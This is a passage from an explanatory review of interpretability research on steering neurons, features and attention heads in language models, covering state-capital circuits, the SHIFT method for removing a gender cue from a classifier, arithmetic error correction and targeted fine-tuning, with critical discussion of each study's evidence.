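| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

The researchers steered each cluster by multiplying its activations by a single factor between −4 and 4. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, and a negative factor reverses their effect. Every cluster except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the new answers were consistent with the clusters' labels. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model named the capital of a different state.

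The "state" cluster may have failed because other neurons have the same effect or because the margin was too large to overcome. The successes also call for caution, because a factor of −4 reverses a neuron's usual effect and makes it four times as strong, which may never happen in normal use.

Arora and colleagues also steered a single neuron, the "say a capital" neuron with the highest attribution score (number 8,079 in layer 23). They tried nine steering factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals and tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. They report that steering this neuron could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in a majority of the questions, but they don't give an exact count.

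This is a large effect for one neuron. The mistaken answer "Texas" would be expected if the model works out the state and then its capital, since interrupting the second step should leave it with the state. Neuronpedia, a website with interactive interpretability tools, has a demonstration on a nearly identical prompt in which suppressing the "capital" step also produced "Texas".

### Replacing Texas with California

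The idea for these clusters came from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers using 30 million learned features. They then traced the answer through these features instead of the model's own neurons, grouped related features by hand, and tested the groups in the original model.

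Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. The method guarantees some of these effects on intermediate features because it holds activations fixed up to a certain layer, so Lindsey and colleagues put more weight on the model's final answers.

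The best evidence comes from swapping the features for one state with those for another. The researchers found the California features in a prompt about Oakland. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is a stronger test than suppression alone because it should produce one particular answer. Similar swaps with other places also worked, which makes it less likely that "Sacramento" is just the model's default answer when the Texas features are suppressed. The features for some places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a question about states.

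The swap shows that the state is a real intermediate step in Claude's answer, but Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut to the answer that runs alongside the two-step path.

Arora and colleagues call the match between their six clusters and these groups striking. It would be more striking if an automatic method had produced the clusters, but they chose 23 of 257 neurons by hand and already knew the earlier groups. The steering results are stronger evidence, because choosing a label can't make the model name a different capital.

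### Fifty questions of the same form

All 50 questions in the single-neuron test ask for the capital of the state that contains a given city. An effect across many of them rules out the explanation that the neuron stores a single fact about Dallas, and shows that the neuron influences answers in the original model.

This result doesn't show that neuron 8,079 would have the same effect in differently worded questions. Its automatic description mentions the word "is" in text about state capitals, so the neuron might matter less when the answer follows another word, or when the question is about the capital of France. Anyone trying to switch off a model's knowledge of capitals would need to test such cases and check the effect on unrelated text.

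*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, ranked the neurons of Google's Gemma-2-2B model by activation difference times gradient, an estimate of each neuron's effect on the output. Steering the top 100 neurons shifted the target logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. But because the top neurons were chosen for their estimated effect, the gap would probably be large even if none of them had a function that anyone could describe.

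A better control is to steer neurons that also have a large effect but carry a different label. If suppressing "Texas" makes the model name the wrong capital, and suppressing "say a capital" makes it name the right state instead of its capital, general damage can't easily explain both errors. The experiments on Llama and Claude both include this kind of control, which makes them more convincing than a single effect would be, however large.

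Even so, they all start from a correct answer and make it wrong. They identify steps in the model's reasoning that an engineer might want to repair, but don't repair any.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues used a circuit to make a model more accurate. Their method, SHIFT, is for classifiers that have learned to rely on the wrong evidence. They tested it on a classifier that had to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could score perfectly by detecting gender alone.

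The classifier was a simple linear one that read the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues had also trained sparse autoencoders on the model's attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Find the features with the largest estimated effect on the classifier's answers, using only the biased training data. This gave a circuit of 67 features.
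2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The person sees the passages of ordinary text that activate the feature most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is removed. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
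4. Optionally, retrain the edited classifier on the same biased data, to recover accuracy lost in the third step.

They measured accuracy on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column below shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, which should ideally be 50% because gender and profession are unrelated in this set. The last column shows accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy of the four.

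| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

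The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Removing the 55 features nearly eliminated its reliance on gender and made it much better at recognising professions. Choosing features by human judgement worked as well overall as choosing them using gender labels, and better on the worst-performing group. After retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although its labelled training data included no male nurses or female professors.

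Most of the steering experiments on arithmetic used the right answer, or a chosen wrong one, to decide which neurons to change. In SHIFT, the experimenter makes one general judgement, that gender is bad evidence for someone's profession, and applies it to every biography without looking up the person's profession. This judgement is still outside knowledge, and it was easy to supply because the unwanted cue was so obvious. People may find it harder to say which features are irrelevant to a diagnosis or a loan decision.

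### What later tests of SHIFT found

Inspecting features by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, gave the job to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were less interested in the classifier than in comparing sparse autoencoders, on the theory that better features should allow cleaner removal of a cue. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

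S = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label − original accuracy).

With the profession figures in the table, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, for the features that people removed and 0.44 for the neurons.

The removal improved biased classifiers in Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. But Claude's ratings agreed only moderately with human ones, even after Karvonen and colleagues had adjusted the instructions using labelled examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Claude tended to miss connections that people saw. This mattered little for comparing autoencoders, because scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81.

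They also tried a faster version without a judge, which trains a separate classifier to detect the unwanted cue and removes the features that influence that classifier most. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a score of this type called Spurious Correlation Removal. This version takes little compute, but it requires identifying the cue in advance and having labels for it, and the original procedure was interesting largely because it required neither.

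The score has since turned out to be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured it repeatedly while training four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B. When the test removed 500 features, the score fell during training, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. When it removed ten, the score still fell for two of the four. Chanin also used artificial data whose true features were known. When the test removed many features, the autoencoders that had best recovered the true ones tended to score worst. He concludes that nobody should use the score to evaluate autoencoders.

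The original result still holds because the classifier did become more accurate, which is what matters to someone who wants a fairer classifier. But successful removal doesn't show that the features are good, possibly because deleting hundreds of poorly separated directions can also remove most of the information about gender, just less selectively.

The benchmark figures also suggest the original 0.86 may not be typical. On a standard autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin found average scores of 0.17 with ten features removed and 0.35 with 500. The comparison is rough because the benchmark removes features at one layer and uses two datasets, while Marks and colleagues removed features throughout a tiny model and tested one pair of professions.

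### Neurons or learned features

Learned features clearly outperformed neurons in the SHIFT experiment. Marks and colleagues couldn't run the full procedure with neurons because they found almost none that a person could interpret. Crowdworkers also rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. On verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

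Arora and colleagues think that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. Earlier work often treated the individual entries of an MLP layer's output vector as neurons. Each entry is a sum over thousands of activations, and nothing in the architecture makes it meaningful by itself. When they used the activations inside the layer instead, the circuits for verb agreement became about 100 times smaller. The better attribution method closed the remaining gap with features. SHIFT's poor results with neurons may therefore be partly due to using output entries, although Pythia-70M is also a much smaller and older model than Llama 3.1 8B.

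Neurons have the advantage of representing the model's activations exactly. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, the sparse autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variance in those activations. The researchers kept this error in the circuit as separate nodes, but a person can't interpret them. If the error contains information about gender, removing every gender feature leaves that information in place.

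*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) suggests that this matters in practice. It replaced the general autoencoders in SHIFT with specialised ones designed to capture rarer concepts. The specialised features explained part of what had previously been error. Without retraining, the change raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5% and overall accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2%. After retraining, the advantage on the worst group was only half a percentage point. The figures for the general autoencoders are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, so they are probably not an independent replication.

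Learned features have other drawbacks. Training the autoencoders takes a lot of compute for a large model. A single concept may also be split across several features, so an experimenter who removes one can miss the rest. The tracing method used on Claude has similar problems, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The main work in steering with neurons is finding out what they do. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, reduced this work by publishing automatic descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they judge to be about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. Arora and colleagues relied on these descriptions for their clusters. Choi and colleagues chose each description from 20 candidates for how well it predicts when the neuron is active, which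 can differ from how the neuron affects the answer. A neuron may also fit its label only loosely. In the cluster table, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, so suppressing it could easily affect questions that have nothing to do with Dallas.

Even a small circuit can be too large for a person to interpret easily. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit has this problem, which is why they discussed only 23 of the 257 neurons. Circuits made of features have the same problem. When Marks and colleagues restricted one of their verb-agreement circuits to 86 nodes so that they could annotate it, its faithfulness was only 0.21.

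Another option is to build models whose own neurons are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts. This avoids the reconstruction error, but it requires training a new model, so it can't help an engineer change an existing one. For existing models, a useful next experiment would be to repeat SHIFT on a larger model, using activations inside the MLP layers as the units and automatic descriptions instead of slow manual inspection.

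## Correcting wrong answers while the model runs

Removing an unwanted cue made a classifier more accurate, but correcting most arithmetic errors requires strengthening the right answer until it outranks the wrong one. It is unclear whether amplifying a model's existing components can do this. Nikankin and colleagues found evidence that seems to suggest it can, despite their doubts about steering.

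The researchers compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. They first checked whether too few heuristic neurons matched the failed prompts, but these prompts had more matching neurons on average than the successful ones. They then added up how much all of these neurons contributed to the correct answer's logit. This total was slightly higher on the successful prompts, so the failures seem to come from neurons contributing too little to the correct answer rather than from missing neurons.

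Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may need fundamental changes to training and architecture instead of steering. They did not run a steering experiment to test whether strengthening a weak push would be enough.

Their measurement covers the push towards the right answer but not the push towards the wrong answer that beat it, and amplification depends on both. Let h be the heuristic neurons' contribution to the margin of the right answer over the wrong one, and let o be the contribution of everything else. The margin is h + o, which is negative when the model is wrong. If later layers don't react, multiplying the heuristic neurons' activations by c changes the margin to

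c·h + o.

This can become positive only if h is positive. Suppose the neurons add 4.0 to the right answer's score and 3.5 to the wrong one's, while the rest of the model adds 1.0 and 1.8. The wrong answer leads by 5.3 to 5.0, but doubling the neurons' activations puts the right answer ahead by 9.0 to 8.8. If the neurons instead add 4.0 to the right answer and 4.5 to the wrong one, doubling their activations increases the wrong answer's lead. The comparison of 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly doesn't show which case is more common.

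### Correcting sums with the right digit supplied

Du and colleagues used their digit-replacement method on sums that Llama3-8B had got wrong. The model made 388 errors in the ones place, and changing the top 50 neurons for each digit corrected 213 of them, or 55%.

Du and colleagues don't say how they chose the new digit for each error. Their method has no way to find it, so they apparently took it from the correct answer. That makes this a known-answer test, in which the researcher uses the right answer to decide what to boost.

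The test is still useful because the knock-out experiments did not show whether the same neurons have any influence when the model is wrong, and this experiment shows that they often do. It also gives a rough upper limit on the share of errors that a system could correct if it had to choose the digit itself. If the system picks the right digit for 80% of the errors, and the edit works as often as it did here, the system will correct about 44% of them.

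The result is weak as a repair, though. A program given the same information could fix the ones place in all 388 cases by overwriting the last digit of the model's output. The experiment also started from a list of known errors, so it doesn't show how many correct sums the method would spoil if it ran on every problem.

The success rate is lower than the 81% Du and colleagues achieved when changing the last digit of a sum to a chosen one. The two figures come from different sums, and the digits involved may explain some of the gap, since some pairs of digits are much harder to swap than others. The model's neurons may also carry unusually mixed signals on the sums it gets wrong.

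### Amplifying reliable attention heads

An intervention can avoid this problem by using correct answers once, to choose components, and then amplifying the same components on every new prompt. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tried this on balanced parentheses, a task that some models fail completely. A typical prompt contains a comment asking for a program that prints the string 454, followed by the unfinished line `print(str(str(454`, where the model has to close three parentheses.

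All seven models in the study have a separate token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so the task is a choice among four tokens. The models were nearly perfect when the answer was one or two parentheses. Their accuracy on longer runs varied widely:

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
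| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues looked for components that favour the right token even when the whole model doesn't. They measured how strongly each attention head's or neuron's output at the last position directly promoted each of the four candidate tokens. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it promoted the right token most. One head in CodeLlama was correct almost 100% of the time on all four versions of the task, while the full model averaged 96%. They concluded that the models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones.

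Their method, RASteer, ranks components in two stages. It first sorts them by how many of the four versions they get right at least 70% of the time. It then orders the components within each group by a score called F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of prompts needing a given token on which the component promotes that token. Precision is the share of the component's promotions of a token that are correct. A component counts as promoting a token if its push on that token is at least half its largest push on any token in the vocabulary. The score is

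F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A head that promotes three parentheses on every prompt has a recall of 1 for that token. If only half the prompts need it, the head's precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. F1 therefore penalises heads that always promote the same answer.

The last step multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Rai and colleagues chose this factor for each model on a separate set of examples. They amplified the same heads at every position of every prompt, so using the method didn't require knowing how many parentheses the prompt needed.

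In GPT-2 XL, amplifying five heads raised accuracy at closing three parentheses from 0% to 100%, and amplifying ten raised accuracy on four to about 100% as well. With the top 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on every version of the task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses, which Rai and colleagues could not explain. The models still closed one or two parentheses correctly when the prompt required it, so a constant bias towards longer runs can't explain the gains.

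Different groups of heads can produce the same improvement. In Pythia, amplifying either of two non-overlapping groups of four heads raised accuracy on four parentheses to nearly 100%. The model evidently had more than one usable source of the right answer.

### Why neurons helped less than heads

Amplifying neurons had little or no effect, especially in the smaller models. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying 60 neurons had no effect on the three-parentheses task, where amplifying five attention heads had been enough.

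Each neuron's fixed value vector may be the reason. One neuron in CodeLlama promotes a single parenthesis when its activation is negative, and both three and four parentheses when its activation is positive. Its activation averages −1.04 on prompts that need one parenthesis and 1.29 on prompts that need four. The activation's sign can therefore separate short runs from long ones, but amplifying the neuron on a prompt that needs four also strengthens the wrong answer of three. An attention head is more flexible because the vector it writes depends on which earlier tokens it attends to.

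Rai and colleagues also compared their ranking with a circuit. They used activation patching, as Nikankin and colleagues had, to rank heads by how much they matter to the task. Amplifying the top heads in this second ranking worked about as well as amplifying those in the first in models with more than a billion parameters, but not in smaller ones. On four parentheses, amplifying 60 of these heads didn't help GPT-2 Small, Medium or Large.

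The likely reason is that some of the important heads work at earlier positions, where they pass information to other components. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying the ten heads that RASteer ranked highest gave about 100% accuracy on four parentheses. When Rai and colleagues also amplified five of the circuit's heads that act at earlier positions, accuracy fell to 4%, and when they amplified ten such heads, it fell close to zero. This is direct evidence that a component can be necessary for a task even if amplifying it doesn't improve accuracy.

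### How general the improvement is

The test prompts for parentheses used the same four templates as the training prompts and differed only in the three-digit number, which doesn't affect the answer. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may exaggerate the method's effectiveness. The experiment doesn't show whether the same heads would help with real code, where brackets are nested around variables, lists and other function calls.

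They checked whether the intervention damaged general coding ability using HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. With the top 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama's score went from 30.5% to 29.9% (one fewer problem solved), Pythia's from 10.4% to 11.0% (one more) and Llama2's from 11.6% to 17.1% (nine more). These results show no sign of serious damage with 20 heads amplified, but the benchmark is too small to detect a modest loss. When they amplified up to 60 heads, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 points.

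The arithmetic results give a better idea of what to expect on a harder task. Rai and colleagues used problems with two numbers from 0 to 500, ranked the heads by recall, and amplified the top 30. The last column shows the net reduction in Llama3-8B's errors as a share of its original errors:

| Operation | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B | Reduction in Llama3-8B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 25.4% → 31.7% | 82.3% → 84.3% | 11% |
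| Subtraction | 0.0% → 2.5% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 14.4% → 34.7% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 23% |
| Division | 19.9% → 34.8% | 78.2% → 79.9% | 8% |

Pythia's accuracy on multiplication more than doubled, though it still got about two-thirds of the problems wrong. GPT-2 XL improved only on division, by four points. Pythia's 0.0% accuracy on subtraction suggests that it may have had trouble with the format, so some of its gains may come from giving a number more often rather than calculating better.

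The gains are real but small, apart from multiplication, for Llama3-8B, the model in which Nikankin and colleagues compared correctly and incorrectly answered prompts. Steering can therefore correct some errors without access to the right answer. Whether amplifying the heuristic neurons would help is still unknown, because Rai and colleagues amplified only attention heads on these problems.

### Large percentages of small probabilities

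Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, argue that a model often has the circuits for a task but does not activate them strongly enough. They compared each neuron's average activation on task prompts, such as arithmetic questions, with its average on neutral text, then multiplied the activations of the neurons with the largest increases. They report improvements of up to 70%.

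Most of their evidence comes from GPT-2 Medium. They tested twelve tasks in arithmetic, poetry, coding and logic, and for each task they tried every combination of 24 layers, seven group sizes and twelve multipliers. That makes 2,016 settings per task and 24,192 in total.

Their measure of improvement is the relative change in the probability of the correct token:

improvement = (probability after − probability before) / probability before.

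On the arithmetic tasks, that probability started between 0.003 and 0.026. Even if the largest reported gain, 70.3%, came from the arithmetic task with the highest starting point, the probability would rise only from 0.026 to 0.044. The model would then give the right answer about 44 times in a thousand instead of 26 under sampling, and its answer might not change under greedy decoding. Akhtar and colleagues don't report how often the model's arithmetic answers became correct.

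The average gain on tasks with a starting probability below 0.07 was 27.85%, enough to raise a probability of 0.026 to 0.033. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, the average gain on arithmetic was 179%, but the highest starting probability was 0.0032, which a gain of that size would raise to 0.009.

Akhtar and colleagues use the starting probability to predict when amplification will work, because tasks with lower starting probabilities improved more (rank correlation −0.76 over twelve tasks). Part of this pattern arises because improvement is measured relative to the starting probability. A probability of 0.5 can at most double, while one of 0.005 can grow two-hundredfold. Under the softmax formula, a boost that raises a probability of 0.01 by 28% raises one of 0.4 by only 15%. The measure doesn't explain the whole difference, however, since the coding tasks, which started between 0.32 and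 0.51, improved by only 3.2% on average.

The method for choosing neurons is also a weakness. A neuron that is more active on arithmetic than on ordinary text may simply respond to digits or question marks, and amplifying it could make many numbers more likely at once. The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. Picking the best of 2,016 settings would produce some impressive gains even if most settings did nothing useful.

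Amplification also impaired an unrelated task. When Akhtar and colleagues multiplied the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5, poetry "fluency" fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. The researchers suggest that the layer 8 edit passes through all the later layers, including those that matter for poetry, while the layer 21 edit comes after the arithmetic is finished. Another possibility is that the poetry neurons are barely active on arithmetic prompts, so multiplying their activations changes little.

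The severity of the poetry loss is hard to judge because Akhtar and colleagues don't define fluency. Elsewhere, they write that the same intervention in layer 8 has almost no effect on poetry. The result is a reason to test for side effects, but not a reliable estimate of their size.

### Steering longer reasoning

The experiments so far change a single token. For harder problems, models usually write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, and a correction has to improve an answer that may come hundreds of tokens later. In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such corrections with sparse autoencoder features.

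They had GPT-4.1 write two versions of the solution to each of 100 mathematics problems, one describing the steps in words and the other giving only the symbols. They ran both through the model they wanted to steer and compared the average activation of each feature. Features for commas and sentence breaks were about equally active in both versions, so a large difference pointed to something more specific, such as numerical expressions. They picked one of the features with large differences and added its vector to the residual stream at every token.

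This method selects a feature by contrast and does not trace a circuit. It also needs no answer to the problem at hand, since the same feature and strength apply to every question. The table shows accuracy before and after steering:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH, levels 3 and 4 | MMLU high-school maths | MathOAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.3% → 62.7% | 21.5% → 21.5% | 24.8% → 27.0% | 30.2% → 32.8% |
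| DeepSeek-Llama3-8B | 82.7% → 85.7% | 78.1% → 79.8% | 73.0% → 76.3% | 78.6% → 83.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.0% → 90.7% | 51.1% → 50.6% | 51.1% → 52.2% | 60.2% → 62.6% |

The largest gains are in DeepSeek-Llama3-8B, a Llama model that the company DeepSeek trained to write long chains of thought. The results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, call for some caution. Li and colleagues report accuracy on the same 300 questions they used to look for the best features and settings, and the gains amount to seven, nine and eight questions.

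Choosing the best of six settings could by itself produce gains of about this size. If steering changes the outcome on 30 of the 300 questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the net effect has a standard deviation of about 5.5 questions. The best of six such settings would then gain about seven questions on average. The improvements on the other benchmarks make luck a less likely explanation, although the 100 problems used to find the features came from MathOAI, one of the four test sets.

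Steering also made the shortest answers longer, and Li and colleagues observed that these answers contained more lines of reasoning and went into greater depth. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the model work longer, which would help with many kinds of error without correcting any specific one. Accuracy rose with steering strength up to a point and then fell, and at high strengths the model often wrote meaningless text.

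For comparison, they ran MathNeuro, an earlier method that identifies neurons important for mathematics and scales up their activations. They used GSM8K problems to identify the neurons and multiplied their activations by 1.1. In DeepSeek-Llama3-8B, accuracy rose most on GSM8K itself, by 2 points. It rose by less than half a point on MATH, but fell by 4.1 points on MMLU and 2.6 on MathOAI.

### Reading a better answer from inside the model

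A fixed intervention makes the same change on every problem, whether or not the model was about to answer correctly. A more selective system would first look for signs of an error. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found such signs in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time.

They gave the model sums with three-digit results and recorded the residual stream at the equals sign. They then trained two sets of probes on these activations, one to predict the first digit the model would write and the other to predict the first digit of the correct sum. In the last layers, the best probes in each set were right more than 90% of the time.

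The second result is surprising because the model answered about half of the sums in this dataset incorrectly. A probe that only copied the model's answer would have been right about half the time. To reach 90% overall, a probe has to predict the correct digit on at least 80% of the sums the model gets wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe was doing the addition itself, using the two numbers in the question. Probes trained at layer 5 could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes for the correct sum succeeded only in much later layers. If the probes could add, they should have succeeded as soon as both numbers were available. Sun and colleagues think the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probe can use better than the model does.

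A system could use such a probe to choose which answer to promote. If the model is about to write 6 but the probe's output is 7, the system could amplify the components that promote 7. Sun and colleagues instead trained other probes to detect whether the model's answer would be wrong, then used the best one to decide when to ask the model again.

The detectors were more than 90% accurate on isolated sums. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on steps of word problems, as long as the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model explained its steps in ordinary language, probes trained on a wider range of sums reached 72% accuracy.

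For the correction test, Sun and colleagues ran a detector on 685 steps from word problems. It flagged 178 steps that were wrong and 22 that were right. After each flagged step, they inserted a short message saying that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo the calculation. Of the five versions of the message they tried, the best two corrected 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. A more forceful version, saying that the step was definitely wrong, corrected only 16 errors and made one correct step wrong.

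Finding the errors was therefore much easier than fixing them. A detector still gives the system a way to decide when to act, which the known-answer tests lacked. Sun and colleagues note that some earlier claims about models correcting themselves depended partly on researchers using the right answers during correction.

### The cost of false alarms

The detector's accuracy was measured on data in which about half of the answers were wrong. Errors are much rarer in normal use. When Sun and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on 319,972 sums, it got only 1.04% wrong. At that error rate, a detector that wrongly flags even a small share of correct answers can raise many more false alarms than true ones.

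Let e be the model's error rate, s the share of errors that the detector flags and f the share of flagged errors that the repair fixes. Let a be the share of correct answers that the detector flags and h the share of those that the repair spoils. The repair improves accuracy only if

e × s × f > (1 − e) × a × h.

Suppose a detector with 90% accuracy flags 90% of errors and 10% of correct answers. In 100,000 sums with 1,040 errors, it will flag 936 errors and 9,896 correct answers, so more than nine in ten flags are false. If asking the model again fixes 11.8% of the flagged errors, it corrects about 110 sums. Asking again therefore increases the number of correct answers only if it makes fewer than about 110 of the 9,896 flagged correct answers wrong, or about 1.1%.

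The table compares this case with two others. The stricter detector is hypothetical. The last row uses the 5.9% error rate that Sun and colleagues found on correctly formatted steps in word problems. All three rows assume that the repair fixes 11.8% of flagged errors.

| Case, per 100,000 answers | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Errors fixed | Highest spoiling rate that does no net harm |
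|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums; flags 90% of errors and 10% of correct answers | 936 | 9,896 | 110 | 1.1% |
| Sums; flags 50% of errors and 1% of correct answers | 520 | 990 | 61 | 6.2% |
| Word-problem steps; flags 85% of errors and 15% of correct answers | 5,015 | 14,115 | 592 | 4.2% |

The stricter detector fixes fewer errors, but the repair can spoil a larger share of the correct answers it flags before overall accuracy falls. Sun and colleagues saw no spoiled answers with their best messages, but they had only 22 false alarms to test. If the true spoiling rate were 12.7%, a sample of 22 would still show no spoiled answers about one time in twenty. The experiment is therefore too small to tell whether asking again would raise or lower accuracy in any of the three cases.

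False alarms would do more harm with a stronger repair. Asking again is fairly safe because the model can repeat its original answer, but an intervention that forces a chosen digit is meant to prevent the model from doing so. If a system forces a probe's digit whenever it differs from the model's answer, every false alarm pushes the model from a correct answer toward a wrong one.

The rates from Llama3-8B allow only a rough estimate of the effect, because they come from a different model and a different digit. If forcing a digit corrects 55% of flagged errors and changes 81% of correct answers, a system using the first detector in the table would fix at most 514 sums and make about 8,000 correct ones wrong.

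A weaker push might avoid some of this damage. If the model's errors tend to have smaller margins than its correct answers, a modest boost could reverse many errors while leaving most correct answers in place. Akhtar and colleagues saw a similar pattern when GPT-2 Medium classified film reviews as positive or negative. Amplification raised accuracy by up to 59 percentage points on the 66 reviews where the model was least certain, and changed nothing on the 45 where it was most certain. But they don't explain how they chose which neurons, positive or negative, to amplify for each review. If they used the correct label, this was another known-answer test, and a system without labels would sometimes push an uncertain but correct answer the wrong way.

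## Retraining only the components that do the work

The methods for correcting answers while the model runs either need a signal for what to promote or apply the same change to every problem. Retraining avoids this choice because it needs the right answers only during training. An engineer finds the components that support correct answers, adjusts their weights to strengthen that support, and then runs the model as usual.

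The usual way to retrain a model is fine-tuning, which continues its training on examples of a chosen task. A program calculates a loss, which is high when the model does badly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. To retrain only some components, the program multiplies each step by a mask:

new weight = old weight − m × η × g,

where g is the gradient of the loss for that weight, η is the learning rate, and m is 1 for weights in the chosen components and 0 for all others.

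Training fewer weights can help for reasons that have nothing to do with circuits. The model may lose less of what it learned earlier and be less likely to memorise its training examples. Beating full fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the experimenters chose the right components. To show that, they would also have to compare their results with those from training a different set of components of the same size, such as a random one, on the same data for the same number of steps.

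### Tuning 32 attention heads

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads involved in arithmetic in two Llama 2 models. They ran each model on prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to", replaced one head's output at a time with its output on "42 nothing 34 is equal to", and measured how much the correct answer's logit changed. Fewer than 5% of the heads had a large effect. In the 7B model, these heads were mostly in layers 12 to 17 and attended mainly to the numbers and the operator.

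The researchers then fine-tuned only the top 32 heads, using the training data from four sets of mathematics problems. In the 7B model this meant 32 of 1,024 heads, or about 1% of the weights. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole model with the same settings. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Benchmark | 7B, original | 7B, all weights | 7B, 32 heads | 13B, original | 13B, all weights | 13B, 32 heads |
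|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 24.6 | 27.4 | 28.7 | 44.6 | 46.3 |
| AddSub | 30.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 | 33.7 | 62.2 | 61.1 |
| SingleEq | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| SVAMP | 34.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| MMLU | 46.0 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 54.8 | 50.2 | 55.0 |
| CSQA | 59.8 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 67.2 |

Tuning 32 heads beat full tuning on three of the four mathematics tests (the first four rows) in both models. It also left scores almost unchanged on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and on CSQA, another general question-answering test, while full tuning lowered both scores by about five points.

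Part of the forgetting may come from the learning rate, which was the same for both methods. A lower rate might have let full tuning keep more of the model's general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also scaled up the gradients when they trained only some of a layer's heads. When they trained four of 32 heads, for example, they multiplied the gradients by eight.

The number of heads tuned made little difference. In the 7B model, tuning eight heads raised GSM8K accuracy to 25.4%, slightly above full tuning, and tuning 64 raised it to 27.3%. This might mean that the first few heads account for most of the gain, or that almost any small group of heads can learn the task.

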